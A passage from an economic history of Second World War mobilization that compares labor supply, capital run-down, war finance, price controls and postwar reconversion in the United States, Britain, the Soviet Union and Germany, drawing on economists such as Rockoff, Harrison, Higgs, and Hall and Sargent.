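| From the unemployed | 5.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| From growth in the labor force | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

The unemployed supplied 57 percent of the added workers and soldiers up to April 1942, but only about a quarter afterwards. This broadly supports Rockoff's account, though the slack lasted somewhat longer than his dates suggest. More than 7 percent of the labor force was still looking for work when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The historian Christopher Tassava puts average unemployment at 9.9 percent in 1941, 4.7 percent in 1942 and 1.9 percent in 1943.

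Unemployment figures also understate the original slack. By Long's estimate, about 1.8 million people may have given up looking for work by 1940. As jobs became easy to find, people like these returned to the labor force, which grew by 119 people for every 100 who joined the armed forces between April 1941 and April 1942. In the last two years of the war, it grew by only about 50 for every 100.

When the Korean War began, American unemployment was about a third of its level before the Second World War. Early in the Korean War, the labor force grew less than half as much for each recruit as it had in 1941–42. This fits the view that the Depression had left the United States with unusually large reserves of labor, though the comparison is only suggestive because the Korean War was much smaller.

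By the autumn of 1943, labor had become a limit on American production. Congress repeatedly refused to conscript civilians, and employers struggled to keep workers. Between 1943 and 1945, manufacturing workers quit at four times the 1940 rate. Boeing's Seattle plant hired 250,000 people in three years, yet it had only 39,000 workers in mid-1943.

As the armed forces shrank after the war, the labor force lost about eight-tenths of the wartime growth that was not due to population. The number of women in the labor force had risen from 13.8 million in April 1940 to 19.8 million in 1945, and it fell to 16.3 million by 1947. Long thinks the draft had brought many women into paid work by taking away family earners and leaving fewer people at home to look after.

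### Soldiers and war workers in the four countries

The table shows Harrison's estimates of the percentage of the working population in war industry and the armed forces. War industry means arms, shipbuilding, engineering, metalworking and chemicals. The first two columns give figures for 1939 for Britain and Germany and 1940 for the other countries.

| Country | War industry, 1939 or 1940 | Armed forces, 1939 or 1940 | War industry, 1943 | Armed forces, 1943 | Total, 1943 |
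|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.4 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 16.4 | 35.4 |
| Britain | 15.8 | 2.8 | 23.0 | 22.3 | 45.3 |
| Soviet Union | 8 | 5.9 | 31 | 23 | 54 |
| Germany | 14.1 | 4.2 | 14.2 | 23.4 | 37.6 |

The Soviet figure for war industry depends on assumptions about how productive arms workers were. The German figure does not show workers who switched from civilian to military products within the same industry.

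In 1943 the United States supplied a larger share of its own output to the war than Britain did, but with a smaller share of its workers. Harrison attributes the low share of American workers in war production to efficient arms plants. Total American employment, including the armed forces, also rose by 42 percent, about three times the British increase and four times the German one, even when the German figure includes foreign workers.

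### Britain's manpower budgets

Britain had fewer unemployed people and slower population growth than the United States. Its armed forces grew by 4.3 million between June 1939 and June 1943. Over the same period, the labor force grew by 2.3 million, and 1.2 million unemployed people found work or joined up. Civilian employment fell by the remaining 0.8 million.

General shortages of labor began in July 1941, two years earlier than in the United States. The government responded by allocating workers through manpower budgets, which compared the number of people the services and industries wanted with the number likely to become available. In the mid-1942 budget, which covered the next 18 months, the services and industries wanted another 2.7 million people, but officials expected only 1.6 million to become available. The government therefore told the ministries that bought weapons to use less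 labor or cut their contracts.

Churchill limited the army to 2 million soldiers in March 1941 and later raised the ceiling to 2.4 million. Harrison estimates that Britain could sustain about one war worker and two civilian workers for each person in the forces. If a larger share of people had served in the forces, either the forces would have run short of weapons or war workers would have run short of food and clothing.

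In December 1941, Britain's National Service Act made everyone aged 18 to 60 liable for some form of war service and introduced conscription for women aged 20 to 30. Conscripted women could choose between the auxiliary forces, civil defence and essential industry. *Women Workers in Essential British Metal and Chemical Industries* (Hart and Roberts, 2023) reports that women's share of jobs in the main war industries rose from 16 percent in 1939 to 37 percent in 1943.

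Officials also asked women with household duties to work part-time. They exempted anyone working 30 hours a week or less from insurance deductions and from rules that could have stopped them from quitting. The number of part-time workers rose from 380,000 in June 1942 to 750,000 a year later.

Long attributes little of Britain's mobilization to compulsion. About half of the added labor came before the act, and the government relied most on coercion in the last two years of the war, when the labor force was shrinking. But the government had turned to coercion because most willing workers already had jobs, so the decline doesn't show that coercion had no effect. By mid-1943 the working week was 9 percent longer than in 1938 and had reached its practical limit.

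### Soviet labor laws and prisoners

The Soviet government relied on compulsion from the beginning. In June 1940, a year before the invasion, it lengthened the standard working day from seven hours to eight and made it a crime to leave a job without permission. After the invasion, managers could order up to three hours of overtime a day, and from February 1942 the state could draft townspeople into war industry and construction.

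Despite these powers, the state took too many workers for the army. In 1941 and 1942, recruiters near the front sometimes took skilled workers from arms plants. The government took until November 1942 to centralize control of recruitment and labor allocation, which Britain had done earlier and with less harm.

Harrison reports that the Soviet economy also used the forced labor of up to 4.3 million German and Japanese prisoners of war. Soviet forces captured many of them in the last months of the fighting, and much of their work therefore went to reconstruction rather than war production.

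### Foreign and forced workers in Germany

Between May 1939 and May 1944, the German armed forces took in 11 million people. The number of German civilians with jobs fell by almost 10 million, because few additional Germans went to work. The total number of Germans working or serving rose by only about 1 million, even before subtracting the dead and missing.

Foreign workers and prisoners filled most of the gap in Germany's civilian workforce. Long puts their number at about 7 million by May 1944, or one in five civilian workers. Harrison puts it at 7.5 million. Including them, the civilian workforce shrank only from 39.4 million to 36.1 million.

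Hitler's government avoided asking German civilians to work more. Average working hours never rose more than 4 percent above their March 1939 level. In January 1943 the government ordered women to register for work, but the results were negligible. As late as July 1944, Speer failed to get approval to move 300,000 to 400,000 domestic servants into war production. The state also reduced the allowances of soldiers' families if they earned wages, which discouraged wives from working.

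Long rejects the idea that Germany had too few women left to recruit. However, Overy points out that women already made up 36 percent of the German workforce before the war, while their share in Britain peaked at 33 percent during it. Germany could have employed more women, but it had less room to expand than the British increase might suggest.

For occupied Europe as a whole, most of this was a transfer of labor. A French metalworker sent to Germany added to German output, but France lost what he would have produced at home. Germany took many of these workers by force, and large numbers died from hunger, exhaustion and violence, especially Soviet prisoners and concentration camp inmates. The supply of workers depended on control of foreign territory. After the Allied landings in France in 1944, few new foreign workers arrived, just as the army began drafting German workers out of the arms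 factories.

### Gross and net investment

Gross investment is everything an economy spends on new buildings, machines and other capital. Net investment is gross investment minus depreciation. If a country invests 18 units a year while 12 units of its capital wear out, its net investment is 6 units. It can cut gross investment to 12 units without reducing its capital stock, but the stock shrinks if it cuts further.

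Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year with capital worth 240, of which 5 percent wears out each year. It normally spends 12 units a year replacing what wears out. If it halves this spending, it has another 6 units for the war immediately, because most of the old machines still work. But its capital falls to 234 units after one year and about 218 after four.

Output then falls too, by about 0.3 percent for each 1 percent reduction in capital, according to a common approximation. On that assumption, output is 3 percent lower after four years, which cancels half of the annual saving. After about nine years, the economy loses more output each year than it saves on replacement.

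Over the first four years, the economy gains 24 units for the war. Restoring its capital later takes 22 units on top of normal replacement, and the economy also loses about 4 units of output in the meantime. Deferring upkeep therefore works much like a loan. It suits a short emergency, when output now is worth more than output later.

The example assumes that all capital is equally important, but worn-out locomotives can stop coal from reaching factories whose own machines are in good condition. In that case output falls much sooner than in the example.

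### What Americans stopped replacing

Private investment was about 15 percent of American GDP in 1941 and fell 64 percent by 1943, which freed resources equal to nearly a tenth of 1941 output. In *Wartime Socialization of Investment* (2004), Higgs puts total net private investment from 1942 to 1945 at minus $6.2 billion, less than 1 percent of output over those years. American businesses and landlords therefore replaced nearly all the capital that wore out but mostly stopped adding to it.

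National accounts miss part of the run-down of civilian capital because they count purchases of cars and refrigerators as consumption rather than investment. Mason and Bossie report that purchases of durable consumer goods fell by half between 1941 and 1945. Carmakers would have built about 10 million more cars from 1942 to 1944 if they had kept up their 1941 rate, but the number of registered cars fell by only about 4 million, from 29.6 million to 25.6 million. Owners kept old cars running instead of scrapping them. The number of cars at least 13 years old more than doubled between 1941 and 1947.

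Builders started about 700,000 homes in 1941 and about 140,000 in 1944. Houses last for decades, so this barely affected the size of the housing stock, and shortages were mainly local.

In 1944, railways carried about twice as much freight and four times as much passenger traffic as in 1940, with only slightly more locomotives and freight cars. They could do this partly because the Depression had left much of their equipment underused, but the heavier traffic also wore out track and trains faster.

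While private investment nearly stopped, the government's net investment from 1942 to 1945 totaled $99.4 billion. Higgs argues that most of it had little or no value beyond helping to win the war, and that official statistics are wrong to count all spending on durable equipment and munitions as capital. A bomber, for example, may last for years without producing anything civilians can use.

Mason and Bossie emphasize the factories, citing an estimate that about a quarter of private manufacturing capital in the late 1940s consisted of plant and equipment the government had built during the war. This is compatible with Higgs's claim about the total. The Defense Plant Corporation's entire program cost at most $9 billion, less than a tenth of the government's net investment, although the Army and Navy also built plants. The United States therefore came out of the war with more factories but a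 backlog of demand for houses and cars.

### Neglect and destruction elsewhere

Britain let its capital run down much further. Just over half of the 11-point fall in domestic investment between 1938 and 1941 came from no longer adding to capital, and the rest from not replacing what wore out.

One British rule was to judge an investment by whether it would pay for itself before the war was likely to end. A new boiler that took ten years to save enough coal to cover its cost was a good investment in peacetime but a poor use of steel in 1942. The United States kept using ordinary financial criteria.

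In loan negotiations with the United States in 1945, the British government estimated the country's backlog of maintenance and replacement at about £900 million. It separately estimated destruction at about £1.5 billion on land and £700 million in lost ships. The backlog therefore made up less than a third of the physical losses.

The Soviet Union cut gross investment the most, to zero in 1942, but the capital it lost to neglect is hard to separate from war damage. Its government claimed that the invaders had destroyed about 30 percent of the country's prewar wealth. That destruction freed no resources for the war effort, so the figure does not measure how much output the country gained by neglecting its capital.

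German investment held up better, and later estimates suggest that even after the bombing, the area that became West Germany had more industrial capital in 1945 than in 1936. Housing suffered far more, because builders put up few new homes during the war and bombing destroyed roughly a fifth of the existing ones.

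## Taxes, loans and price controls

American factories built tanks in 1943 with the labor and steel available that year, whether the government paid for them with taxes, loans or new money. Borrowing from its own citizens could not postpone the use of those resources, but it did affect who gave up spending during the war and who could claim goods afterwards. As in Keynes's comparison of taxes with deferred pay, taxpayers gave up goods permanently, while bond buyers could expect repayment.

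The US Treasury took a similar view of its task. According to Bunk's *War Bonds*, Treasury officials did not think finding the money was particularly difficult, and valued bond sales as a way to make people save instead of spend.

### How four governments paid

The table gives approximate figures for the whole war. The American row covers the cost of the war, while the others cover all central government spending, so small differences mean little.

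| Country | Taxes | Borrowing and new money | Government debt | Official consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45 percent | 55 percent | nearly sevenfold | up about 30 percent |
| Britain | about half | about half | about threefold | up about 30 percent |
| Germany | about a third, plus an eighth from occupied countries | about half | about tenfold | up just over 10 percent |
| Soviet Union | most, including payments from state firms | the rest | – | ration prices almost flat, market food about tenfold by 1943 |

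Borrowing and money creation share a column because they overlap. When a bank buys a government bond by crediting the government with a new deposit, the government borrows and the money supply grows. In the Soviet Union, where the state owned the banks, currency in circulation almost quadrupled.

The inflation figures in the last column are a poor guide to how much excess spending power each country had. Germany relied on borrowing more than Britain did but reported much less inflation, because its government froze most prices in 1936 and rationed most consumer goods from 1939.

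### American income tax and war bonds

Tassava reports that the number of Americans paying federal income tax rose from 4 million in 1939 to 43 million in 1945. The bottom rate reached 23 percent and the top rate 94 percent, and the average rate peaked at 20.9 percent in 1944. In 1943 employers began withholding the tax from each paycheck. People had previously paid it the following year, so withholding gave the government its money sooner and stopped workers from spending it first.

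Taxes covered less than half of the war's cost. Borrowing made some sense for a temporary emergency, because it let the government spread the taxes over many years. Rockoff believes the government also wanted to hide the cost of the war. Conservatives in Congress blocked some of the highest proposed tax rates because they feared the rates would outlast the war.

The government sold bonds to ordinary households in two ways. From December 1941, employers could offer payroll plans, which put part of each paycheck, ideally 10 percent, into bonds. By June 1944, 27.6 million people were taking part. The Treasury also organized eight national bond drives, with rallies, posters and volunteers who went door to door.

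Personal saving rose from 5.2 percent of GDP in 1940 to 19.2 percent in 1942, but people might have saved this money even without the bond program, since their incomes were rising and they could not buy cars or refrigerators. Brunet, Hilt and Jaremski (2024), in *Assessing the Effects of the WWII Bond Drives on Household Savings*, tested whether the program added to saving. They compared counties' purchases of Series E bonds, which only individuals could buy, with the flow of money into local bank accounts. If households had only moved savings from banks into bonds, each extra $100 of bonds would have reduced bank deposits by $100.

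The comparison at first suggested that bonds did not reduce deposits, probably because richer counties had more money for both. Brunet and her coauthors therefore used only the differences in bond purchases that they could predict from each county's participation in the bond drives of 1918. They estimated that each $100 of bonds reduced deposits by $65, which leaves $35 of new saving. Bonds replaced deposits almost completely in counties with little manufacturing, where few employers ran payroll plans, but deposits fell by only $35 for each $100 of bonds in counties with more manufacturing.

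Brunet and colleagues conclude that payroll plans raised saving, while the drives mostly moved it from one place to another. Their evidence is indirect because they could not see how many people in each county had joined a payroll plan. Civic habits that led a county's residents to buy bonds in 1918 may also have affected how much residents saved in 1944. In an earlier paper, *War, Pandemic, and Household Saving* (2021), Brunet attributed about 60 percent of the unusual wartime saving to a combination of savings incentives, government spending and limits on what people could buy.

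### Capped interest rates and new money

To sell so much debt without paying high interest, the government relied on the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In April 1942 the Federal Reserve fixed the rate on short-term Treasury bills at three-eighths of 1 percent, and it kept longer-term rates low as well. It did this by offering to buy government debt at a set price:

1. The Treasury issued more debt than investors wanted at the fixed rate.
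2. The Federal Reserve bought the remainder and paid by crediting banks with new reserves.
3. Banks used the reserves to buy more government debt, or lent to customers who bought it.
4. Interest rates stayed low, but the amount of money in the economy grew.

According to Hall and Sargent's *Three world wars* (2022), the Federal Reserve bought only 7 percent of the new debt issued during the war. But its promise to buy more made bonds almost as safe and easy to spend as cash. Banks' bond purchases also expanded the money supply. In Rockoff's account, money creation mattered more in the first year after Pearl Harbor than later.

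Hall and Sargent calculate how the United States covered the extra cost of the war, which came to 118 percent of one year's GDP. Additional taxes paid for 30 percent of it, additional debt held by private investors for 46 percent and new money for 10 percent. Most of the rest came from growth and inflation, which made existing debt smaller relative to GDP. If a government owes 50 and GDP is 100, a 10 percent rise in prices lifts GDP to 110, and the government can borrow another 5 without raising its debt-to-GDP ratio.

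Their tax share is lower than the 45 percent in the table because they count only the rise in taxes above a prewar baseline. Federal revenue grew from about 8 percent of GDP in 1941 to more than 20 percent in 1945, and the first 8 points would have been collected without the war. The tax share also depends on the starting date, and is 38.5 percent if the calculation begins in September 1939 instead of December 1941. In the First World War it was 21 percent.

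### How German savers financed the war without choosing to

Germany did not hold public bond drives. Many families had lost their savings in the war loans of 1914 to 1918, which the inflation of the early 1920s had made worthless, and a failed campaign would have revealed that people lacked confidence in the regime. The government instead used what Germans called silent finance:

1. Employers paid wages, and rationing limited what families could buy with them.
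2. Families deposited the money they couldn't spend in savings banks and other banks.
3. The banks had few other borrowers, because the government restricted private building and investment, so they bought government debt.
4. The government spent the money on the war, which created new incomes that families again couldn't fully spend.

A German with a savings account was therefore lending to the government, often without realizing it. This resembled Keynes's deferred pay, but without an agreed repayment plan. The method worked only while rationing and price controls kept families from spending their whole wage.

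German war finance left Germans with large savings and very little to buy. After the war the Allies kept the price controls in western Germany, and the Information Economy Project describes city workers spending their weekends searching the countryside for bread and milk. A currency reform in 1948 removed the excess money by converting 100 old marks in a savings account into about 6.50 new ones.

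### From selective price control to a general freeze

American officials first tried to control individual prices. The Roosevelt Institute (2020) summarizes the case for controls made by John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist who directed federal price control until 1943. The usual view is that inflation means people are spending more than the economy can produce, so the government has to reduce total spending. Galbraith pointed out that inflation can also begin with a few scarce inputs. If copper becomes expensive, the makers of everything that contains copper raise their prices. The government can then stop the rise at its source by controlling the price of copper and rationing it.

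Selective price controls could not cope with a general increase in spending. When the government caps the price of shirts but not of coats, people use the money they save on shirts to buy coats, and clothing makers switch to coats because coats are more profitable. In the six months before April 1942, consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 10.3 percent.

In April 1942 the Office of Price Administration issued the General Maximum Price Regulation, which barred most sellers from charging more than their own highest price in March 1942. In July the National War Labor Board, which settled wage disputes, limited general wage increases to about 15 percent above January 1941 levels, to match the rise in living costs since then.

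The price freeze had two serious weaknesses. Farm-state members of Congress had protected many farm prices from control, so food kept getting more expensive and workers wanted higher wages to pay for it. Each shop also had its own price ceilings, so customers could not easily tell whether a price was legal.

Employers also competed for workers. The Oregon Secretary of State's *Holding the Line on Inflation* describes an ice and fuel plant with 14 employees that had to replace 12 men in one week, as workers left for better pay in places such as the Portland shipyards.

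In April 1943 President Roosevelt ordered officials to "hold the line" on prices and wages and to stop looking for reasons to make exceptions. The Office of Price Administration then introduced new food price ceilings in dollars and cents, which shoppers could check themselves. Official consumer prices, which had risen by about 8 percent in the first year of the general freeze, rose by only about 4 percent between April 1943 and August 1945.

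### Why price controls needed rationing

Suppose shops have 100 pounds of meat and customers want 150 at the legal price. Without rationing, the meat goes to whoever reaches the shop first, or the butcher saves it for friends and people who pay extra. If officials issue coupons for 100 pounds, everyone can buy a share, and no one can legally buy without a coupon. Rockoff argues that rationing made price controls fairer and reduced the incentive to break them. But some people still wanted more than their ration and others less. Economists have often suggested letting people sell unused coupons, but Rockoff knows of no case in which the United States tried it.

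The government also allocated materials directly to industry. When prices cannot rise, they no longer direct steel to its most urgent use, so officials have to allocate it. The Controlled Materials Plan did this for the main metals and kept firms from using them for more profitable civilian products.

Controls also depended on consent. Unions promised not to strike, employers promised not to lock workers out, and the government promised to hold down prices and wages. Rockoff describes this as a bargain among the three. Unions would have had little reason to accept wage limits if food prices had kept rising. Most people also believed the emergency was real and would end.

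The Soviet Union combined fixed ration prices with free food markets, where workers bought what their rations did not cover. Sellers at these collective-farm markets charged nearly seven times as much as state shops for the same volume of goods in 1943, judging by the markets' shares of retail spending and of goods sold.

This arrangement let the government supply the people it most needed without paying market prices, while other food reached the towns through private sales. But the extra money went to farmers, who could find little to buy with it. The government recovered some through taxes and through war loans that few people dared to refuse. In December 1947 it canceled much of the rest by replacing every ten old rubles of cash with one new ruble.

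### Testing the critics' case

Consumer prices rose an average of 3.5 percent a year under the American controls, from April 1942 to June 1946, according to figures by Rockoff that Tassava cites. In the six months after June 1946, when most controls lapsed, prices rose at an annual rate of 28 percent.

Critics doubt that the low wartime inflation figure was real. The Independent Institute's *A Bogus Example of Controlling Inflation with Price Controls* argues that the government controlled only the prices that sellers reported. Sellers could reduce quality, make customers wait, or require them to buy one product to get another. The Cato Institute's *Let's Not Romanticize World War II Price Controls* objects to calling the program a "total success" and points to the large bureaucracy it required.

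Rockoff agrees that evasion was common. He found signs of it even in coal, gasoline and fuel oil, which are hard to adulterate without customers noticing. The Office of Price Administration employed 2,000 to 5,000 investigators and 500 to 1,000 attorneys at various times. It also had thousands of part-time volunteers, but it still missed many violations.

Estimates by Mills and Rockoff and by Friedman and Schwartz suggest that hidden inflation left the official price level about 5 to 8 percent too low by 1944. If the whole error had built up since April 1942, it would add about 2 to 3.5 percentage points a year to official inflation, bringing the actual rate to about 6 or 7 percent. That is roughly twice the official rate but still below the 10.3 percent rate before the freeze. The calculation is rough, because both estimates cover more than consumer goods and neither includes the time people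 spent in queues. But it suggests that controls slowed inflation as well as hiding some of it.

Hidden inflation also makes the price surge of 1946 look worse than it was. The official index rose at an annual rate of 28 percent for six months, a total increase of about 13 percent. If the index was still 5 to 8 percent too low in June 1946, much of that increase reflected prices people were already paying.

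A stronger objection is that controls only postponed inflation. Rationing and price ceilings did not remove people's savings, and much of that money remained when the controls ended. Hall and Sargent find that 7 to 12 years after the start of each world war, American prices were about 73 percent higher than when it began (55 percent on their logarithmic scale). The increase was about the same for both wars, although the United States had used only limited price controls in the First World War.

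However, this comparison understates what the government achieved in the 1940s, because the Second World War cost about three times as much as the First relative to GDP. From the start of each war to the later peak in prices, the money supply grew by about 12 or 13 percent a year, but wholesale prices rose by 15.3 percent a year in the first period and 8.7 percent in the second. Controls can't explain all of the difference, since output also grew far more in the Second World War.

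Even temporary price controls were useful because they kept prices and wages from pushing each other up while the government was buying weapons, and protected people on fixed incomes when food was most in demand. By the time prices rose, factories were making consumer goods again.

### What the bondholders lost

The delayed inflation reduced the real value of what the government repaid. In 1942 a saver could pay $75 for a Series E bond that returned $100 ten years later. Consumer prices rose by a little over 60 percent in those ten years, so the $100 bought about as much as $61 had in 1942, almost a fifth less than the saver had lent.

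Investors in other government debt did no better. Hall and Sargent calculate that someone who held a mix of all Treasury securities from the start of the war, and reinvested the interest, had lost 30 percent in real terms by 1951. Federal debt held by private investors fell from 90 percent of GDP in 1945 to 36 percent in 1960. Hall and Sargent attribute 71 percent of this fall to inflation, 29 percent to economic growth and 24 percent to budget surpluses. These add up to more than 100 percent because interest payments raised the debt ratio.

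People who had lent the government their wartime savings therefore bore part of the cost that it had seemed to postpone. Brunet, Hilt and Jaremski, in *Inflation, War Bonds, and the Rise of Republicans in the 1950s*, find that counties where people bought more war bonds moved towards the Republicans in the presidential elections of the 1950s, after two bursts of inflation under a Democratic president.

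President Harry Truman had bought war bonds as an army captain in 1918 and seen their price drop. When the Korean War began, he wanted to pay for it with taxes. In 1951 he told Congress that taxes in the Second World War had been too low and that Americans had "paid in inflation" for the difference. Federal revenue rose almost as fast as spending during the Korean War, but spending increased by only about 6 percent of GDP, compared with about 35 percent in the Second World War.

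### Wage controls and inequality

Wage controls coincided with a sharp fall in American inequality, which economists call the Great Compression. *Can the Great Compression Be Explained by Wartime Wage Controls?* (Vickers and Ziebarth, 2024) estimates the most that the controls could have contributed to this fall.

From 1943 the National War Labor Board set a maximum wage, or "bracket", for important jobs in each region, often about 10 percent below the average wage for the job. If the average was $1.00 an hour, an employer could raise a worker from 70 cents to the bracket of about 90 cents without special permission, but a worker who already earned $1.20 could not get a raise.

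*The Labor Earnings Distribution During and After World War II*, an earlier draft by Vickers and Ziebarth (2024), explains the calculation, which assumes that employers raised every worker below the bracket up to it and gave no raises to anyone above it. Under these assumptions, the gap between high and low earners, measured as the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th, would have shrunk by about 29 percent between 1939 and 1945. The real effect was probably smaller, because employers did not have to give the permitted raises and some evaded the limits.

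The brackets could also have closed about a sixth of the 1939 gap in average pay between states. Many covered several states, so a stenographer in Oklahoma, where pay was low, had the same bracket as one in Texas. But because each job had its own bracket, the brackets did little to bring clerks' pay closer to engineers'. Education and race strongly affected which jobs people held, so the controls cannot explain much of the fall in the pay gaps between more and less educated workers or between white and Black workers.

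Any effect on the pay gap within jobs and regions may also have disappeared quickly. By 1949, that gap was only about 5 percent smaller than in 1939, although errors in the 1950 census data make this figure unreliable. Vickers and Ziebarth cannot tell whether the brackets never had their full effect or whether pay differences returned once the board closed in 1945.

Other research supports their doubts about controls as a general explanation. The pay of the median top executive fell by about 29 percent relative to average earnings between 1940 and 1949, and *The Compression in Top Income Inequality during the 1940s* (Frydman and Molloy, 2011) finds that salary restrictions and taxes explain little of this decline. Wage inequality still fell after adjusting for inflation. *A Real Great Compression* (Frydman and Molloy, 2024) uses separate price indexes for different groups of workers and finds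 that they faced similar inflation because they spent their money in similar ways.

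## The return to civilian production, 1945 to 1947

The American government canceled most of its war orders within weeks of Japan's surrender in August 1945. Defense spending fell from about 37 percent of GDP in the year ending June 1945 to about 5 percent in the year ending June 1947. That drop of 32 percentage points in two years was about as large as the rise between 1941 and 1943.

Labor moved back to civilian work even faster. Soldiers, the armed forces' civilian staff and workers filling military orders grew from 8.5 percent of the labor force in mid-1941 to 39.4 percent in mid-1943. Their share fell from 39.2 percent in mid-1945 to 8.9 percent a year later, so the return took half as long as the buildup.

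| | 1944 | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces at mid-year (millions) | 11.5 | 12.1 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Unemployment (percent) | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Real GDP (1944 = 100) | 100 | 99 | 88 | 87 |
| Real private consumption (1944 = 100) | 100 | 106 | 119 | 122 |
| Private investment (percent of GDP) | 4.1 | 5.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Personal saving (percent of after-tax income) | 25.5 | 19.7 | 9.5 | 4.3 |

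The output row combines *Real Gross Domestic Product* and *Real Gross Domestic Product, Transactions*, two tables from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. The investment row comes from FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, and the consumption row from growth rates published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

Americans consumed 25 percent more in 1947 than in 1941, the best prewar year. Businesses and landlords also began adding to their capital again. Net private fixed investment rose from minus $1.9 billion in 1944 to $19.9 billion in 1947, according to FRED's *Net private domestic investment*.

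The car industry took longer to recover than these totals suggest. Ford finished its first postwar civilian car in July 1945, and most early models were 1942 designs, which saved time on retooling. But the industry built only about 70,000 cars in 1945 and 2.1 million in 1946, far below its 1941 output, partly because strikes closed General Motors and the steel mills.

### Why unemployment stayed low

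Many government economists had expected a slump. In August 1945 the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, which coordinated the transition, warned that 8 million people could be out of work by spring 1946, but unemployment that year averaged about 2.3 million. Business executives had been more optimistic. In a *Fortune* poll of May 1944, 51 percent expected their company's prospects to be better after the war than before it, and 9 percent expected worse.

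About 22.5 million people left military-related work between mid-1945 and mid-1947. Civilian employers added some 16 million jobs, and unemployment rose by 1.4 million. The labor force shrank by the remaining 5 million or so, as many wartime workers returned to school, housework or retirement. If those who left had stayed and found no work, unemployment in 1947 would have been about 11 percent instead of 4.

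The GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education, explains only a small part of the low unemployment. It supported about 800,000 students in September 1946. If all of them had been unemployed instead, the unemployment rate would have been 1.4 percentage points higher.

Higgs argues that families did not draw down their wartime savings, although spending from those savings is the usual explanation for the new civilian jobs. The public's cash and bank deposits rose from $151 billion in November 1945 to $169 billion in December 1947, and individuals kept their government bonds.

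Families could raise their spending just by saving less of what they earned. A family with an after-tax income of 100 in both years that saved 25 in 1944 and 4 in 1947 would have raised its spending from 75 to 96 and still added to its savings. Nationally, lower saving accounted for about half of the $41 billion increase in consumer spending between 1945 and 1947, and higher incomes accounted for the rest.

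Accumulated savings probably still mattered, because families with plenty saved had less reason to save more. Many also had a worn-out car or refrigerator to replace. The government forecasters had underestimated how much of their incomes people would spend once those goods were back in the shops.

Manufacturers also needed to clear their factories. A plant full of half-finished bombers couldn't make cars until the government removed the bombers and paid for the work done on them. Congress had prepared for this with the Contract Settlement Act of 1944, which let firms draw advance payments on their claims and gave the government 60 days to remove its property after a firm asked. Chiffrephilia's *1946 & all that* (2010), a blog post that gives no source for these figures, reports that the War Department canceled nearly $23 billion of contracts in August 1945 alone and that 2.5 million people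 lost war jobs in the first month of peace.

The government lifted most controls on materials within months and most price controls during 1946. It also repealed the wartime excess profits tax, which helped after-tax corporate profits rise from $9 billion in 1945 to $20 billion in 1947. Higgs thinks the recovery depended above all on investors' confidence that the government would respect their property, citing the polls and rising share prices. But taxes fell and sales boomed at the same time, so this evidence can't isolate the effect of confidence.

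### Why measured output fell in 1946

In the official series that Higgs used, real GDP fell by 20.6 percent in 1946. Coolidge Review's *The Mystery of the Missing Depression* notes that this would be the worst contraction in American history, worse than that of 1932. But private output (GDP minus government purchases) rose by 29.5 percent in the same series. Current official figures put the fall in GDP at 11.6 percent.

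The two series differ mainly in how they value weapons. Suppose an economy makes 40 tanks and 60 cars in one year, and 5 tanks and 75 cars in the next. If a tank is worth as much as a car, output falls from 100 to 80, or by 20 percent. If a tank is worth two cars, output falls from 140 to 85, or by 39 percent.

The older GDP series valued every year's output at 1987 prices. Landefeld and Parker explained in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth* (1997) that this exaggerated the postwar fall because defense equipment was much cheaper just after the war than in 1987. The Bureau of Economic Analysis now compares output in each pair of consecutive years using prices from both years, then multiplies the annual changes together. This method reduced the measured fall in GDP between 1944 and 1947 from 25 to 13 percent.

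At current prices, output rose by 0.4 percent in 1946, according to FRED's *Average of GDP and GDI, current dollars*. Consumers spent $23.7 billion more than in 1945, and private investment rose by $20.7 billion, according to DBnomics' *Gross private domestic investment*. Together, these increases offset most of the fall in government purchases.

The measured fall in real output therefore depends on how much prices rose, which is hard to judge because price controls ended. The official price index for private output rose by 21.8 percent between 1945 and 1947. Friedman and Schwartz's index, which corrects for inflation hidden by the controls, rose by only 9 percent, although it covers a slightly different set of goods. If the smaller figure is more accurate, official statistics overstate the fall in total output and understate the growth of private output.

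Some of the fall was real, because Americans were working less. The number of people at work, including soldiers, fell by about 9 percent between mid-1945 and mid-1947. Average weekly hours in civilian jobs also fell by about 5 percent, according to the economics blog TheMoneyIllusion. Together these changes could account for roughly all of the 13 percent fall, even if output per hour did not change.

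The blog also attributes the apparent collapse in productivity to the fact that GDP included soldiers' pay but recorded hours excluded their work. When a soldier became a clerk, his new pay replaced his army pay in GDP, while recorded hours rose by a full working week.

Higgs argues that anyone who dismisses the depression of 1946 as a statistical illusion should also doubt the wartime boom, since both come from the same accounts. He is right that both depend on how statisticians value weapons. But output rose during the war partly because people worked more, and it fell after 1945 partly because they worked fewer hours, so neither change was entirely an illusion.

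### What became of the war plants

Government and business spent about $26 billion expanding industrial facilities during the war, and the government paid more than 65 percent. Jaworski and Yang (2025), in *Did War Mobilization Cause Aggregate and Regional Growth?*, collect three estimates of how much of this investment was useful after the war. A federal agency suggested in 1946 that peacetime industry could use three-quarters of the value of the new plants. The historian Gerald White estimated 15 percent, based on Defense Plant Corporation records. Another historian, Paul Koistinen, considered a quarter to a third of the $26 billion more reasonable.

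Basic materials plants were the easiest to reuse because their products did not have to change. *Guns and Ice Cream* reports that government-built plants supplied about half of the country's aluminum in 1947. They also made all of its synthetic rubber, which was about half of the country's total rubber output. The government sold or leased aluminum plants to Reynolds and Kaiser, ending Alcoa's near-monopoly. It kept most of the rubber plants until 1955.

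Large assembly plants were harder to fill. Kaiser-Frazer, a new carmaker, took over Willow Run but left the mass market within a decade. The aircraft engine plant in Chicago went to Preston Tucker, whose company built only about 50 cars before it failed.

Civilian output grew by a third in 1946. Mason argues that this would have been impossible without plant and equipment built for the military, but that overstates the case, because manufacturers also got back millions of workers and the prewar factories they had converted. By Field's calculations, war plants still made up about a quarter of manufacturing capital in 1948. But he values plants at what they cost, less retirements, so his figure does not show how useful they were.

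### Whether mobilization raised later growth

Jaworski and Yang estimate the long-run effect of the new plants by comparing about 2,900 US counties between 1920 and 1990. More than 200 of these counties received a new war plant. Their calculation has three steps:

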